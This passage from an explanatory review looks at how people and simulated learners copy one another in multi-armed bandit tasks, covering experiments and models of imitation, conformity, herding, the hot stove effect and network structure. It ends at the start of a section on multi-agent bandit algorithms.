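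Participants did the opposite, putting in more effort when their partner could see it, and more on a joint project than on separate ones. They became less optimistic after failures and expected their partners to do the same, so they were not simply confused. Brütt attributes the extra effort to people setting an example for their partners. The experiment suggests that teams with a shared prize can largely overcome free-riding, but it had no teams with individual prizes, so it does not show how much the shared prize contributed. Also, a success ends the project, whereas a bandit player who finds a good arm can keep using it.

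One player's failure can also encourage a partner to explore, depending on what it reveals. In *Exploration in Teams and the Encouragement Effect* (von Essen, Huysentruyt and Miettinen, 2019), two people took turns looking for a shared prize hidden in one of several places. If the first person looked in one place and found nothing, the prize was more likely to be in each of the others, so the second had more reason to look. People explored more in this game than they contributed in a comparable game without the uncertainty. Free-riding may therefore be less of a problem in a bandit where players know that one of many arms is good, because ruling out a bad arm makes the rest more attractive, than in a bandit with one risky arm, where a failure makes the next attempt less attractive.

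The courtyard experiment by Deffner and colleagues directly compared individual and group pay. When coins were concentrated in a few rich patches, people with group pay became more selective as a round went on, favoring patches that were close and had fewer people on them. People with individual pay showed no such change. Groups also faced something like the trade-off between exploiting and exploring. Staying close together helped them over the next several seconds, because members could share a patch that somebody had found. Over longer periods, groups did better if they had spread out, because they found more new patches.

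Deffner and colleagues also had 40 people search the courtyard alone, who generally collected more coins than members of groups. Toyokawa and colleagues found the opposite, but the solo searchers in the courtyard had no competitors for the coins. Group pay in the courtyard could help both by encouraging search and by discouraging people from crowding onto the same patch. Only the encouragement to search would carry over to a bandit, where players can share an arm without loss.

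In the map-guessing experiment by Bazazi and colleagues, which is less like a bandit, the effect of pay depended on whether people could see the group's average. With both kinds of trial combined, there was no strong evidence that the two pay schemes led to different amounts of variety in people's answers.

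## What people copy, from whom and how much

In the free-riding models, players draw the right conclusions from what they see each other do. Real people may copy a neighbour without knowing how the neighbour's choice turned out, or ignore a neighbour who knows more than they do.

### Learning from choices and from payoffs

Morishita and Suzuki distinguish two ways of learning from another player. Imitation means learning from the other player's choices, and emulation means learning from the payoffs those choices brought. If a partner chooses a good arm but happens to get a low payoff, an imitator becomes more likely to choose that arm and an emulator less likely. In the brain-imaging studies they review, emulation correlates with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which also tracks the value of a person's own rewards. Imitation correlates with activity in the lateral prefrontal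 cortex, which researchers associate with working out other people's intentions.

People imitate and emulate at the same time. In *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?*, participants saw a partner's choices and payoffs but not their own payoffs. Their choices depended on both the partner's earlier choices and earlier payoffs, and a model that combined imitation with emulation fitted their behaviour better than a model of either alone.

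### Two models of imitation

In the model that researchers call decision biasing, other people's choices shift the player's current choice but leave the player's own estimates alone. The chance of choosing arm x is:

P(x) = (1 − γ) × own(x) + γ × n(x)^θ / (sum of n^θ over all arms)

Here own(x) is the chance that the player would choose x from experience alone, and n(x) is the number of other players who chose it in the last round. The weight on copying, γ, runs from 0 to 1. The exponent θ measures conformity. When θ is 1, the player copies each arm in proportion to its popularity. Larger values make the player copy the most popular arm more often than that.

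Suppose a player estimates that arm A pays off 60 per cent of the time and arm B 40 per cent. With a typical rule for turning estimates into choices, this player would choose B 31 per cent of the time when alone. Now suppose the player sees that three of four others chose B. With γ = 0.3 and θ = 1, the chance of choosing B rises to 0.7 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 44 per cent. With θ = 3, the three-to-one majority counts as 27 to 1, and the chance rises to 51 per cent.

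In the other model, value shaping, the player treats a choice they have seen as if it had earned them a small reward. After seeing someone choose arm d, the player changes the arm's estimated value Q(d) as follows:

Q(d) ← Q(d) + α × [1 − Q(d)]

With α = 0.2, a player who sees one person choose B raises their value for B from 0.40 to 0.52, and now chooses B 42 per cent of the time. Seeing a second choice of B raises the value to about 0.62 and the chance of choosing B to 52 per cent.

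The models differ most in how long the influence lasts. Under decision biasing, the player goes back to choosing B 31 per cent of the time as soon as there are no new choices to see. Under value shaping, B keeps its higher value until the player pulls it and learns otherwise.

Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, tested which model describes people better. In two experiments, 24 and 44 participants repeatedly chose between two symbols. In one experiment, the better symbol won 70 per cent of the time and the worse symbol 30 per cent. In the other, they won 60 and 40 per cent of the time. Between their own choices, participants saw which symbol another player picked, but not whether it won.

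Earlier experiments had alternated one observation with one choice, so they could not show whether an observation influenced more than the next choice. Najar and colleagues sometimes let participants make several choices in a row. Copying dropped less between the first and second choice after an observation than decision biasing predicted. Value shaping fitted better, and it was also the best model for data from 302 people who played a two-armed restless bandit.

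Participants in these experiments had one partner at a time, so the results provide no evidence about conformity, which requires a majority to follow. Toelch, Bruce and colleagues (2010), in *Humans copy rapidly increasing choices in a multiarmed bandit problem*, showed 23 people how 20 earlier players had chosen among three decks of cards. The best-paying deck changed about once every five rounds. Participants chose the most popular deck 66 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice.

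The comparison with random choice shows that people copied, but not that they used a conformist strategy, as Toelch and colleagues describe it. Someone who copied one of the 20 earlier players at random would also choose the most popular deck more than a third of the time. Participants conformed only if they chose that deck more often than the earlier players did.

Participants also followed trends. They saw two successive rounds of the earlier players' choices and tended to switch to decks that were gaining players. In 16 rounds where popularity gave little guidance, five of the 23 people consistently chose the deck that was gaining. A model that uses only the latest counts can't capture this behavior. Following trends is sensible in a restless bandit, because a deck that has just become the best won't be popular yet.

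### Do people copy too little?

Many researchers have concluded that people copy less than they should. How much they should copy depends on how well the others choose and how well the learner could do alone.

If two people estimate the same quantity with equal accuracy and independent errors, each should give the other's estimate a weight of one half. *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* reports a mean weight of 0.37, so on average people favoured their own estimates. People gave more weight to a peer when they were unsure themselves and when the peer was confident. In *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex*, people who were unsure sometimes relied more on a confident peer than on themselves.

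In a bandit, the best amount of copying is the amount that would earn the learner the most, given what the others do. Mesoudi and colleagues cite eight publications that found people copying less than this. The participants came from Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden, and the tasks varied, so the result doesn't depend on one design. One of the eight pools many economic experiments in which people guess in turn after seeing earlier guesses. According to *Learning Through Imitation*, a later analysis of such experiments with more data found a weaker tendency to copy too little, and another study found this tendency only when people's own information conflicted with other people's choices.

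Mesoudi and colleagues suspected the bias might be specific to Western participants. They compared 292 students from four groups: British students, Chinese students who had recently moved to Britain, students in Hong Kong, and students in Chao Zhou, a relatively traditional city in mainland China. Participants designed an arrowhead over 30 hunts. After the first hunt, they could replace their design with one that an earlier player had used, and they could see the earlier players' scores.

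The Chao Zhou students copied about twice as often as the other groups. In the first season of 30 hunts, Mesoudi and colleagues' regression implies that British men copied on about 14 per cent of hunts and Chao Zhou men on about 26 per cent. The figures for women were 19 per cent for the British and 33 per cent for the Chao Zhou students. Hong Kong students and recent immigrants copied about as much as British students.

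In the second season, people who copied more scored higher in all four groups, which suggests that most participants would have gained by copying more. Why some groups copied more than others is less clear. Mesoudi and colleagues suggest that contact with Western culture reduces copying, but participants' scores on a questionnaire about individualism did not predict how much they copied, and all the mainland students came from one university.

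In a third season, the best design changed three times without warning. Theory predicts less copying in this case. The Chao Zhou students copied as much as before, and the other three groups copied more. One explanation is that people copy when they are uncertain, even if the uncertainty comes from a change that also makes other people's knowledge less reliable.

Najar and colleagues' results also suggest that people give too little weight to others' choices. Participants learned more from their own payoffs than from the other player's choices, even when that player picked the better symbol 80 per cent of the time and they themselves picked it less than 75 per cent of the time. Each choice they saw from this player was better evidence than each payoff they received. The player was four times as likely to choose a symbol if it was the better one, whereas a symbol the participant chose was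 only 2.3 times as likely to win if it was the better one, or 1.5 times in the experiment with the closer odds.

Participants could not have known this at the start. They had also been led to believe that the other player was a fellow participant, but it was a computer whose choices were independent of each other. A real learner's choices tend to repeat, so ten of them contain less information than ten independent ones. It may therefore have been reasonable for participants to give the other player's choices less weight.

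Researchers disagree about why people underuse what others know. *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* argues against one possible cause in laboratory studies. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* presents a model in which people who form their own opinions are less accurate but gain influence, because others want to hear a range of views. This might explain why people generally trust themselves, but they can't gain influence this way in an experiment where no one else hears their opinions.

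### When newcomers stop watching

Suganuma and colleagues let people decide how long to watch a computer player before making their own choices. In their game, 185 students faced a bandit with 30 arms for 100 trials. They had to watch for the first 15 trials, and could then start choosing at any point up to trial 60. While they watched, they earned whatever the computer player earned. Once they started choosing, they could not go back to watching.

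More than half of the participants left at the first opportunity, whether they had seen the computer player's choices, its payoffs or both. Those who saw only payoffs tended to stay longer, and 7 of the 62 stayed until the limit.

People who left the better-informed player early probably lowered their payoffs only a little. Someone who sees only payoffs starts from nothing whenever they leave. If they leave after trial 15 instead of trial 60, they give up the payoffs from the computer player's 31st to 75th trials, but they get 45 more trials of their own and so reach their 85th trial of practice instead of their 40th. If they learn as fast as the computer player, they gain slightly from this exchange.

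People's behaviour after leaving is better evidence of underuse. On a scale from 1 (worst arms) to 6 (best), those who had seen both choices and payoffs averaged 4.48, those who had seen only choices 4.26, and those who had seen only payoffs 3.96. Only the highest and lowest averages differed significantly. People who had seen only choices did worse than the computer player over the same trials, although they knew which arms it favoured. Even among those who had seen both choices and payoffs, about half chose a mix of arms that had little in common with the computer player's.

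More information also made people explore less. Over the last 40 trials, those who had seen both choices and payoffs picked the best arm less often than the computer player. Those who had seen only choices explored more after leaving, and Suganuma and colleagues report that they found the best arm as often as the computer player. But the estimate for that comparison is so imprecise that a large difference in either direction remains possible.

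### Copying when it adds no information

A benchmark that assumes people reason perfectly can be misleading. In *Learning Through Imitation*, groups of eight guessed whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. The split was six to four, and each member drew one ball per round for 20 rounds. Some participants saw every ball drawn, while others also saw everyone's earlier guesses.

The guesses added no information about the urn beyond what the balls showed, so an ideal reasoner would ignore them, count the balls and name the more common colour. Yet people who saw the guesses gave the right answer about 5 per cent more often, and agreed with each other more. They used the guesses mostly when the two colours were nearly tied. In those cases, they named the more common colour 79 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for people who saw only the balls.

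Other people's guesses helped because people miscount, but not always in the same way. If seven people each got a close count right 73 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 91 per cent of the time. By this standard, participants imitated too little even here. But following the majority probably helped less than this calculation suggests, because everyone saw the same balls and some people copied earlier guesses, so their errors overlapped.

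Groups of eight also did better than groups of four when members saw both balls and guesses, as one would expect if people were using each other to correct mistakes. Only three sessions tested people who saw just the balls, and all three were online, which weakens the main comparison. Half of the sessions with guesses took place in a laboratory, although results there were very similar to those online.

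This changes what counts as copying too much. An ideal reasoner would have ignored the guesses, but responding to them made real participants more accurate. In a bandit, another player's choice can help in the same way if the learner has seen all of that player's payoffs but has forgotten or misjudged some of them.

### Whom people choose to watch

Free-riding theory suggests that people should prefer to watch someone who explores a lot. *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* tested this with 55 people, after a pilot with 20. The bandit had three arms that paid off 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the time. Participants watched two simulated partners play 30 trials each, then chose one to watch for 60 trials of a new game. One partner nearly always chose the arm with the highest estimated payoff, and the other chose much more randomly.

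Most people preferred the steady partner. The regression implies that a typical participant chose the exploratory partner only about 27 per cent of the time. In a further analysis, a partner's success was the best predictor of participants' choices. The partner's predictability also mattered, but the amount of information its choices produced had no reliable effect.

The preference for steady partners, which Morishita and Suzuki call a "reliability-seeking" bias, wasn't necessarily a mistake. The exploratory partner was so random that it would choose the best arm only about 46 per cent of the time even if it were given every arm's true payoff. Participants had to keep track of the results from all three arms to benefit from watching it, whereas they could usually just copy the steady partner. People who preferred steady partners imitated more, and the 52 people who chose each type at least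 once imitated more when with the steady one.

The steady partner also earned more than the exploratory one, so the experiment cannot show whether people would avoid an equally successful explorer. The arms never changed, whereas in a restless bandit, a steady partner may miss a change that an exploratory one would notice.

A partner is harder to judge when their payoffs are hidden. Najar and colleagues used a computer player that picked the better symbol 80 per cent of the time in some conditions and 20 per cent in others. People copied the player when it chose well and largely ignored it when it chose badly. Najar and colleagues explain this with a model in which learners copy more when the other player agrees with them and less when it disagrees.

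This rule works well for learners who are already mostly right. But a learner who has settled on the wrong symbol will lose trust in a good player just when following that player would help most. The rule also needs a large difference in skill. In the data from 302 people, the better of two recorded players was right about 84 per cent of the time and the weaker one 60 to 64 per cent. Participants copied the better player more than the weaker one only if the researchers had told them the players' intelligence test scores.

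### When the same arm pays people differently

In all these experiments, the partner and the learner had the same arms with the same payoffs. Outside the laboratory, a restaurant that suits one person may not suit another. In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward* (Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues, 2024), people in groups of four each had 14 clicks to search a grid of tiles. Neighbouring tiles paid similar amounts. Each player had a different grid, but the grids were correlated at about 0.6, so the best areas were roughly the same for everyone but the best tile differed. Players saw each other's choices and payoffs.

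People searched closer to a partner's last tile when it had given the partner a high reward. They copied the exact tile more often, and the share of clicks on an adjacent tile rose by about twice as much. This suggests that they took a partner's success as evidence about an area, which neither decision biasing nor value shaping predicts. Because a tile has up to four adjacent tiles, the larger rise doesn't mean that people preferred a particular neighbour to the tile itself.

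Witt and colleagues propose a model called social generalization, in which players learn from a partner's payoff as they would from their own but treat it as less reliable. The model represents this by adding noise to everything learned from others. They found the best amount of noise by simulating populations of agents and letting the highest scorers reproduce. At that amount, about 3.3, one payoff from a partner moves a player's estimate for the same tile about 23 per cent of the way towards that payoff. The amount that best described participants was about 12.6, at which the estimate moves only 7 per cent of the way.

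Here too, people relied on others less than would have benefited them, and participants who relied on others more earned more. But the benchmark is only approximate, because the successful agents in the simulation varied considerably in how much noise they used.

When Witt and colleagues reduced the correlation to 0.1 without changing the instructions, most people stopped using their partners' results. In another experiment, each person played some rounds alone and some in groups. People scored higher in groups and were less drawn to tiles they knew little about, which suggests that watching others partly replaced their own exploration.

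The ice-fishing game shows what happens when a partner's success is misleading. In *Decision-Making in a Social Multi-Armed Bandit Task*, the hole that gave one student a fish 90 per cent of the time gave the other a fish only 30 per cent of the time, and the reverse. The third hole paid 60 per cent for both. A student who gave the partner's results as much weight as their own would think that all three holes paid 60 per cent. These are the averages for 26 students, with choices counted over the last 80 of 100 turns:

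| | Choices of worst hole | Choices of middle hole | Choices of best hole | Total fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7 | 17 | 56 | 76 |
| With a partner | 18 | 32 | 30 | 63 |

A partner's presence might have lowered scores for other reasons, such as distraction, so Yosef and Deák (2025) gave the control group a companion too in *Joint Action and Reward-Seeking in a Social Probability-Learning Task*. Of their 61 participants, 32 played in pairs, and the other 29 sat across from an assistant who pressed a "Next" button between their turns but did not fish.

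In the first game, people in pairs chose their worst hole about 8 percentage points more often than the control group did, but this difference disappeared in the second game. The effect on choices of the best hole was similar in size but not quite statistically significant. Misleading partners therefore did some harm at first, but people learned to ignore them within about 100 turns.

Members of a pair also resembled each other in how consistently they chose their own best hole, with a correlation of 0.78 in the first game and 0.61 in the second, though these figures are imprecise because there were only 16 pairs. Yosef and Deák call this emulation, meaning adopting a partner's strategy instead of learning from the partner's payoffs. Another explanation is that when a partner keeps catching fish at a hole that rarely works for you, you can easily see that the holes differ. You would then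 find your own best hole sooner without copying any strategy.

Participants in the ice-fishing game had no warning that the holes might give different rewards to different players, whereas Witt and colleagues told their participants that each player was looking for a different substance. In both experiments, people relied less on their partners when the partners' results did not apply to them.

### Learning when to copy

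People may learn how much to copy the same way they learn which arm is good. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) tested this idea in six experiments with 1,941 people. In the model, an arm has features, such as its colour and the share of other players who chose it. The learner estimates the arm's payoff by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. After each payoff, the learner adjusts the weights in proportion to how surprising the payoff was.

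Suppose all weights start at zero and a player tries an arm that 80 per cent of others chose. If the arm pays 1 and the learning rate is 0.25, the weight on popularity rises by 0.25 × 1 × 0.8, to 0.2. The player then sees two new arms, one chosen by 80 per cent of others and one by 20 per cent. They expect 0.16 from the first and 0.04 from the second, so they now lean towards the majority's choice when they know nothing else about the arms. If popular arms had repeatedly paid less than the player expected, the weight would be negative and they would favour the less popular arm.

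In the first experiment, with 285 people, the majority chose the better of two options in one condition and the worse one in the other. Participants then faced two new options that paid equally well. On the first trial, 92 per cent of those who had seen the majority choose well followed it, compared with 30 per cent of those who had seen it choose badly. A second experiment, with 244 people, showed others' average payoffs instead of their choices. The regression implies that 97 per cent of people followed high payoffs after these had been a good guide, and 34 per cent after they had been a bad one.

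Participants learned to follow a good majority more thoroughly than they learned to avoid a bad one, which suggests that they were already inclined to follow majorities before the experiment. Even so, most people went against the majority when it was bad. In contrast, Najar and colleagues' participants ignored a player who was wrong 80 per cent of the time rather than doing the opposite, which would have worked as well as copying a player who was right 80 per cent of the time.

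The experiments show that rewards can change copying within a session, but not that people acquired their usual copying habits this way. If people did, the differences Mesoudi and colleagues found between groups might reflect how well copying had worked for each group's members in the past. Someone who had often found that other people's choices didn't suit them would also copy too little in an experiment where everyone faces the same payoffs.

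## When copying helps a group and when it locks the group in

Copying too little loses a player some payoff, but a group whose members copy too much can get stuck on a poor arm, because each member's choice also serves as information for the others. In the decision-biasing model, the outcome depends mainly on the copying weight and the conformity exponent.

### How a majority sustains itself

Suppose each member of a large group chooses between arms A and B, and would choose A 60 per cent of the time based on experience alone. If members copy each arm in proportion to its popularity (an exponent of 1), the share choosing A settles at 60 per cent whatever weight they give to copying. The only effect of copying is then to make the group adjust more slowly when its members' own preferences change.

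With an exponent of 3, copiers exaggerate whatever majority they see. If the copying weight is 0.3, the share choosing A rises from 60 per cent to 65 in the next round and 68 in the one after, then levels off at 70, so the group chooses better than its members would alone. If the weight is 0.6, the share levels off at 83 per cent when at least about 45 per cent start on A. When fewer do, it settles at 27 per cent, although everyone's own experience still favours A. This outcome, called herding, can happen among conformists choosing between two arms only if the weight multiplied by the exponent is greater than 1.

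Now suppose B becomes the better arm, and members' own experience gradually changes until it would lead them to choose A only 40 per cent of the time.

| | Copying weight 0.3 | Copying weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A while A is better | 70% | 83% |
| Share still choosing A after B becomes better | 30% | 73% |

The group that copied more did better before the change and much worse after it. The example overstates how well both groups would do after the change, because it assumes that everyone finds out B has improved. Players can learn this only by pulling B, and those in a group that has herded onto A pull it less often.

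Small groups escape lock-in more easily because a few chance choices can break up the majority. If everyone is on one arm and each member tries the other at random in one round out of five, most members will try the other arm in about 10 per cent of rounds in a group of three, but in only 0.6 per cent in a group of ten.

### 699 people and an arm that improves

*Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, 2022) builds on an earlier online experiment that tested what groups do when the best arm changes. In that experiment, 573 people played in groups of 2 to 27 and another 126 played alone. They chose among three slot machines for 70 rounds, and group members saw how many others had chosen each machine in the previous round. For the first 40 rounds, one machine was better than the other two. In round 41, one of the poor machines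 became the best without warning.

The researchers varied the difficulty by changing the gap between the machines' average payoffs, which was 1.26 cents in the easy version, 0.74 in the moderate one and 0.30 in the hard one. They then fitted the decision-biasing model to each person's choices.

| | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average conformity exponent | 1.65 | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| Group members who tended to follow the majority | 79% | 82% | 65% |
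| Groups compared with solo players before the change | No clear difference | Better | No clear difference |
| Effect of larger group size after the change | Better | Worse | Slightly worse |

In the moderate version, copying both helped and hurt groups. Groups were ahead of solo players from round 9 to round 40, fell behind for a few rounds after the change, and were clearly ahead again only in the last four rounds. Larger groups had more trouble leaving the old machine. In the easy version, where people conformed less, larger groups adapted better than smaller ones.

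People gave copying a weight of about 0.3 on average, and most reduced it as the game went on. They gave it more weight in larger groups but did not conform more strongly. The low weight probably explains why no groups herded onto a machine regardless of its quality. In simulations with a high weight and a high exponent, groups settled on a good or a poor machine almost at random. The estimates from the moderate version give a weight times exponent of about 0.9, just below the level at which the two-arm group can get trapped.

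When they gave weight to others' choices, some people in the hard version also avoided popular machines or chose nearly at random. Their choices kept the group exploring but made it less accurate.

The researchers concluded that herding is most likely when large groups face difficult tasks. The comparison between the easy and moderate versions supports this, but the hard version barely does. In their simulations of the moderate version with the fitted settings, small groups did better than large ones in 69.5 per cent of runs after the change. Group size made almost no difference in the hard version, where large groups did better in 50.8 per cent of runs.

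The evidence on group size is also thin. In the easy version, the large groups had 12 to 16 members each and 43 people in total, so there were at most three of them. Group size also depended partly on how many people turned up, and late arrivals tended to end up in smaller groups.

### Why people abandon a good risky arm

People can also get stuck on a worse arm without copying anyone. In one of Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's tasks, a safe arm gave about 150 points, while a risky arm gave 550 points with probability 0.3 and 50 with probability 0.7. The risky arm was better on average, at 200 points, but a first pull had a 70 per cent chance of giving only 50.

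If players pulled the risky arm until its average so far fell below 150 and then moved to the safe arm for good, about 80 per cent would eventually leave the risky arm, even though it is the better one. Most of them would leave after a single pull. They would never discover that they had underrated the arm, because they would have stopped pulling it. Good luck can also mislead players, but those who overrate the risky arm keep pulling it and so discover their mistake.

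Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect can occur even if people only try an arm less often after a bad experience, without avoiding it completely. The effect can also distort online reviews, because shoppers who avoid a badly reviewed product don't write the new reviews that might correct its score.

In the standard learning model, the effect depends on how much weight a player gives to the latest payoff (the learning rate) and how strictly the player chooses the arm that looks best (strictness). A player with a high learning rate lets one bad payoff outweigh many earlier good ones, and a strict player seldom retries an arm that looks worse. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's main simulations used a safe arm that always paid 1 and a risky arm that paid 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Solo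 learners end up preferring the safe arm if learning rate × (strictness + 1) exceeds 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, this happens when strictness is above 3.

### How copying keeps people sampling

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier found that moderate copying usually helps, even though most of the people available to copy have also given up on the risky arm.

Suppose a disappointed player would choose the risky arm 5 per cent of the time if acting alone. Of the nine other group members, two are on the risky arm and seven are on the safe one. With a copying weight of 0.3 and an exponent of 1, the player's chance of choosing the risky arm rises to about 10 per cent, because even though most of the group avoids that arm, the group still chooses it more often than the player would alone. With an exponent of 2, the chance is about 6 per cent. With an exponent of 4, it falls below 4 per cent, so copying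 makes the player less likely to try the risky arm than they would be alone.

Each extra pull of the risky arm gives the player another chance to win 550 points and raise their estimate of its value. As players return to the risky arm, fewer choose the safe one, so copiers find the safe arm less attractive. If most players come to choose the risky arm, conformity draws still more to it.

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier also described this process with a simpler model of a whole population. A fixed share of the people who pull the risky arm come away preferring it, and the rest come away preferring the safe arm. Without copying, people who are not on the arm they prefer move to it with probability 0.7 per round, and people who are on it move away with probability 0.2. If 70 per cent of those who pull the risky arm come to prefer it, the equations give these long-run outcomes:

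| Copying weight | Conformity exponent | Share on the risky arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 79% or 21%, depending on where the group starts |

Without copying, most people end up on the safe arm because those who have a bad experience with the risky arm seldom return to it. Some conformity helps because once most of the group chooses the risky arm, others follow. Too much conformity can keep a group on the safe arm if it starts there.

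Part of the improvement comes from the extra exploration alone, so people who sometimes chose at random would also improve somewhat. But random choice can't build a large majority on the better arm. Morishita and Suzuki describe separate evidence that other people can increase exploration. In one experiment, participants explored more when they played alongside highly exploratory agents.

### Did people return to the risky arm?

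Toyokawa and Gaissmaier tested the prediction online with 185 people playing alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. Everyone made 70 choices and was paid for their own points. Group members saw how many people had chosen each arm in the previous round, but not what those people had earned. The best arm was risky in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, the risky arm averaged 101 points and the safe one 150.

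The effect was in the predicted direction but modest. In the three tasks with a good risky arm, people whose learning settings made them more prone to the hot stove effect chose that arm less often. Within groups, people who gave more weight to copying chose it more often, but most participants still did not switch to it.

One reason is that people copied little. The average copying weight was between 0.08 and 0.12, and the average conformity exponent was between 1.4 and 1.8. Most people also learned slowly, which limited the hot stove effect and left less for copying to correct than in the simulations. The measure that must exceed 2 for solo learners to prefer the safe arm in the main simulations averaged only 0.8 among people playing alone and 1.1 among those in groups.

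The experiment gives stronger evidence that people copy in the way the model assumes than that copying improved their choices. The researchers did not control how much each person copied, but estimated it from the same choices they were trying to explain. Someone who kept returning to the risky arm for another reason might therefore appear to have copied more. A stronger test would vary how much people could see of each other's choices, in a task where solo players reliably give up on the better arm.

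### Where the rescue fails

Copying can't help a group recover from a poor choice when the copying weight and the exponent are both high, because members then follow the majority even when it is wrong. Both must be high for this to happen. In simulated groups of five with moderate copying weights, one extreme conformist did little harm because the other members' choices kept changing.

Copying can also do harm when the risky arm is bad, because the extra sampling that helps people rediscover a good arm also leads them back to a poor one. In the simulations, this harm was smaller than the benefit of copying when the risky arm was good. In the experiment, copying slightly worsened people's choices when the risky arm was bad. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier argue that copying is still useful overall because riskier options often have higher average rewards in the real world. That depends on the setting,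 and their experiment provides no evidence about how often it is true.

In simulated groups whose members had different learning rates, those most prone to the hot stove effect did much better than they would have alone, while those least prone to it did slightly worse, especially when they were in the minority. These mixed groups still did better on average than groups whose members all had the same learning rate. But groups whose members differed in copying weight did worse on average than uniform groups, because some members gained little from the group while others hardly used their own experience.

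The result might change if people could see each other's payoffs as well as their choices. People who copy the highest earner may be drawn to risky arms whether or not those arms are good on average, because in a large group someone will usually have been lucky.

Groups can also benefit when their members give slightly too much weight to evidence that favours the arm they already prefer. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* reports this effect in simulations where agents saw each other's choices and payoffs, and the arms' payoffs never changed. The bias would probably be a disadvantage in a restless bandit, where payoffs do change, because it makes agents slower to leave a favourite arm.

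### Seeing only a few neighbours

In all these groups, everyone could see everyone else. Xi and Toyokawa (2025), in *Collective Behavior Emerging from Social Learning Strategies and Network Structures*, simulated a ring of 50 agents, where each could see the choices of 2, 12, 22 or all 49 others. They found that seeing more agents had much the same effect as conforming more strongly.

Suppose 30 per cent of agents are on the risky arm and the conformity exponent is 4. An agent that sees the whole group and copies it will choose the risky arm only about 3 per cent of the time. In a ring, an agent sees only its two neighbours. Often there is one on each arm, and the agent is then equally likely to copy either, however strong its conformity. Averaged over the ring, agents that copy choose the risky arm 30 per cent of the time. Seeing fewer others therefore keeps the less popular arm in use.

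Copying helps only if agents would otherwise explore too little. When the better arm was risky, solo agents tended to avoid it, and agents with two neighbours did better than they did. When both arms varied equally, solo agents did well, and agents with two neighbours did worse. With more links, it became more likely that some groups would settle on the better arm and others on the worse one.

In the simulations, larger groups were more likely to split in this way when every agent saw half the group, but less likely to when every agent saw a fixed 10 or 20 others. Large groups of people might therefore avoid some of the herding seen in the 699-person experiment if each member saw only a few others. However, the simulations used a copying weight of 0.6 and an exponent of 6, both well above the average estimates for people, and gave every agent the same number of neighbours, which is rare in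 real networks.

### Pairs searching a map

Copying is less likely to lock players in when they can also learn about nearby arms from a choice. In *Insights about the common generative rule underlying an information foraging task*, Naito, Katahira and Kameda (2022) gave people six grids of 165 boxes each, with 25 choices per grid. Neighbouring boxes paid similar amounts. Forty-seven people searched alone and 74 searched in pairs. Members of a pair saw which box their partner had just chosen, but not what it paid.

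People in pairs scored about 3.3 points more per choice, on grids where the best box was worth between 80 and 120 points. They were no more likely to find the best box. Their advantage came from settling on good boxes sooner, and they tried fewer new boxes after the first eight choices. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, a partner's choice made both the chosen box and the boxes around it more attractive, so a person could follow a partner to a promising area and still try a new box there.

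In simulations with the fitted model, agents earned more with a small to moderate amount of imitation than with none, and earned less with a large amount. The participants typically imitated at a level within the range that increased earnings.

The advantage of pairs also grew from one grid to the next. Naito and colleagues think that working in pairs helped people learn how similar neighbouring boxes were, and that they could apply this to new grids. In the fitted model, the median estimate of how similar people believed the boxes to be was 1.59 for people in pairs and 1.86 for people alone, on a scale where the true value was 1.5. Partners' beliefs also resembled each other, which may be a sign that they learned from one another. But partners saw the six grids in the same order, while the unrelated people used for comparison generally did not, and this could partly explain the resemblance.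 The estimates also combine all six grids, so we can't tell from them whether beliefs improved over time.

### From everyone to no one

Members of a herd may stay on an arm after it stops being the best. Heavy copying causes a different problem in the model of Mori and colleagues, where players look for a good arm that sometimes goes bad. Everyone who knows the arm notices immediately when it changes, so the whole group loses its knowledge at the same time, and hardly anyone searches for a replacement.

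Take a group of 100 players and a single good arm. A search succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and copying always succeeds if anybody knows the arm. In each round every player acts once on average, and the good arm changes about every 3.3 rounds. The model's formulas give these results:

| Chance of copying instead of searching | Time when nobody knows the arm | Time when more than 90 know it | Average number who know it |
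|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.1% | 25 |
| 0.7 | 9% | 35% | 65 |
| 0.9 | 23% | 36% | 58 |
| 0.99 | 75% | 12% | 19 |

When players copy 99 per cent of the time, the group needs about ten rounds to find the new arm after a change. Once one player finds it, the others can learn it by copying, and about 90 per cent of players know it a little over two rounds later, unless it changes again first. When it does change, they all lose it at once. The group therefore alternates between long periods when nobody knows the arm and short ones when nearly everyone does.

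At a copying probability of 0.7, an average of 65 players know the good arm, but the number often swings between very few players and almost the whole group. Some swings are worth accepting, because a group that only searches is steadier but has an average of just 25 players on the good arm.

Even when there are several good arms and no conformity, copying concentrates players on the popular ones. Mori and colleagues calculated that in a very large population with many good arms, the swings become disproportionately large once the copying probability exceeds the search success rate divided by the sum of the search and copying success rates. With the success rates above, this threshold is only 9 per cent.

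A very large population can still do well above this threshold, but the size it needs rises steeply as copying increases.

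## How much learning algorithms explore when they share a bandit

An engineer who programs every agent in a group can prevent free-riding by setting how much each one explores. *The Gossiping Insert-Eliminate Algorithm for Multi-Agent Bandits* (Chawla, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of several web servers that each choose which advertisement to show for the same search term. The servers face the same bandit and share the same goal, so they are limited mainly by how much they can communicate. Other algorithms share a bandit with agents that have different owners and aims, so they face the same conflicts as human players.

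### The upper-confidence-bound rule

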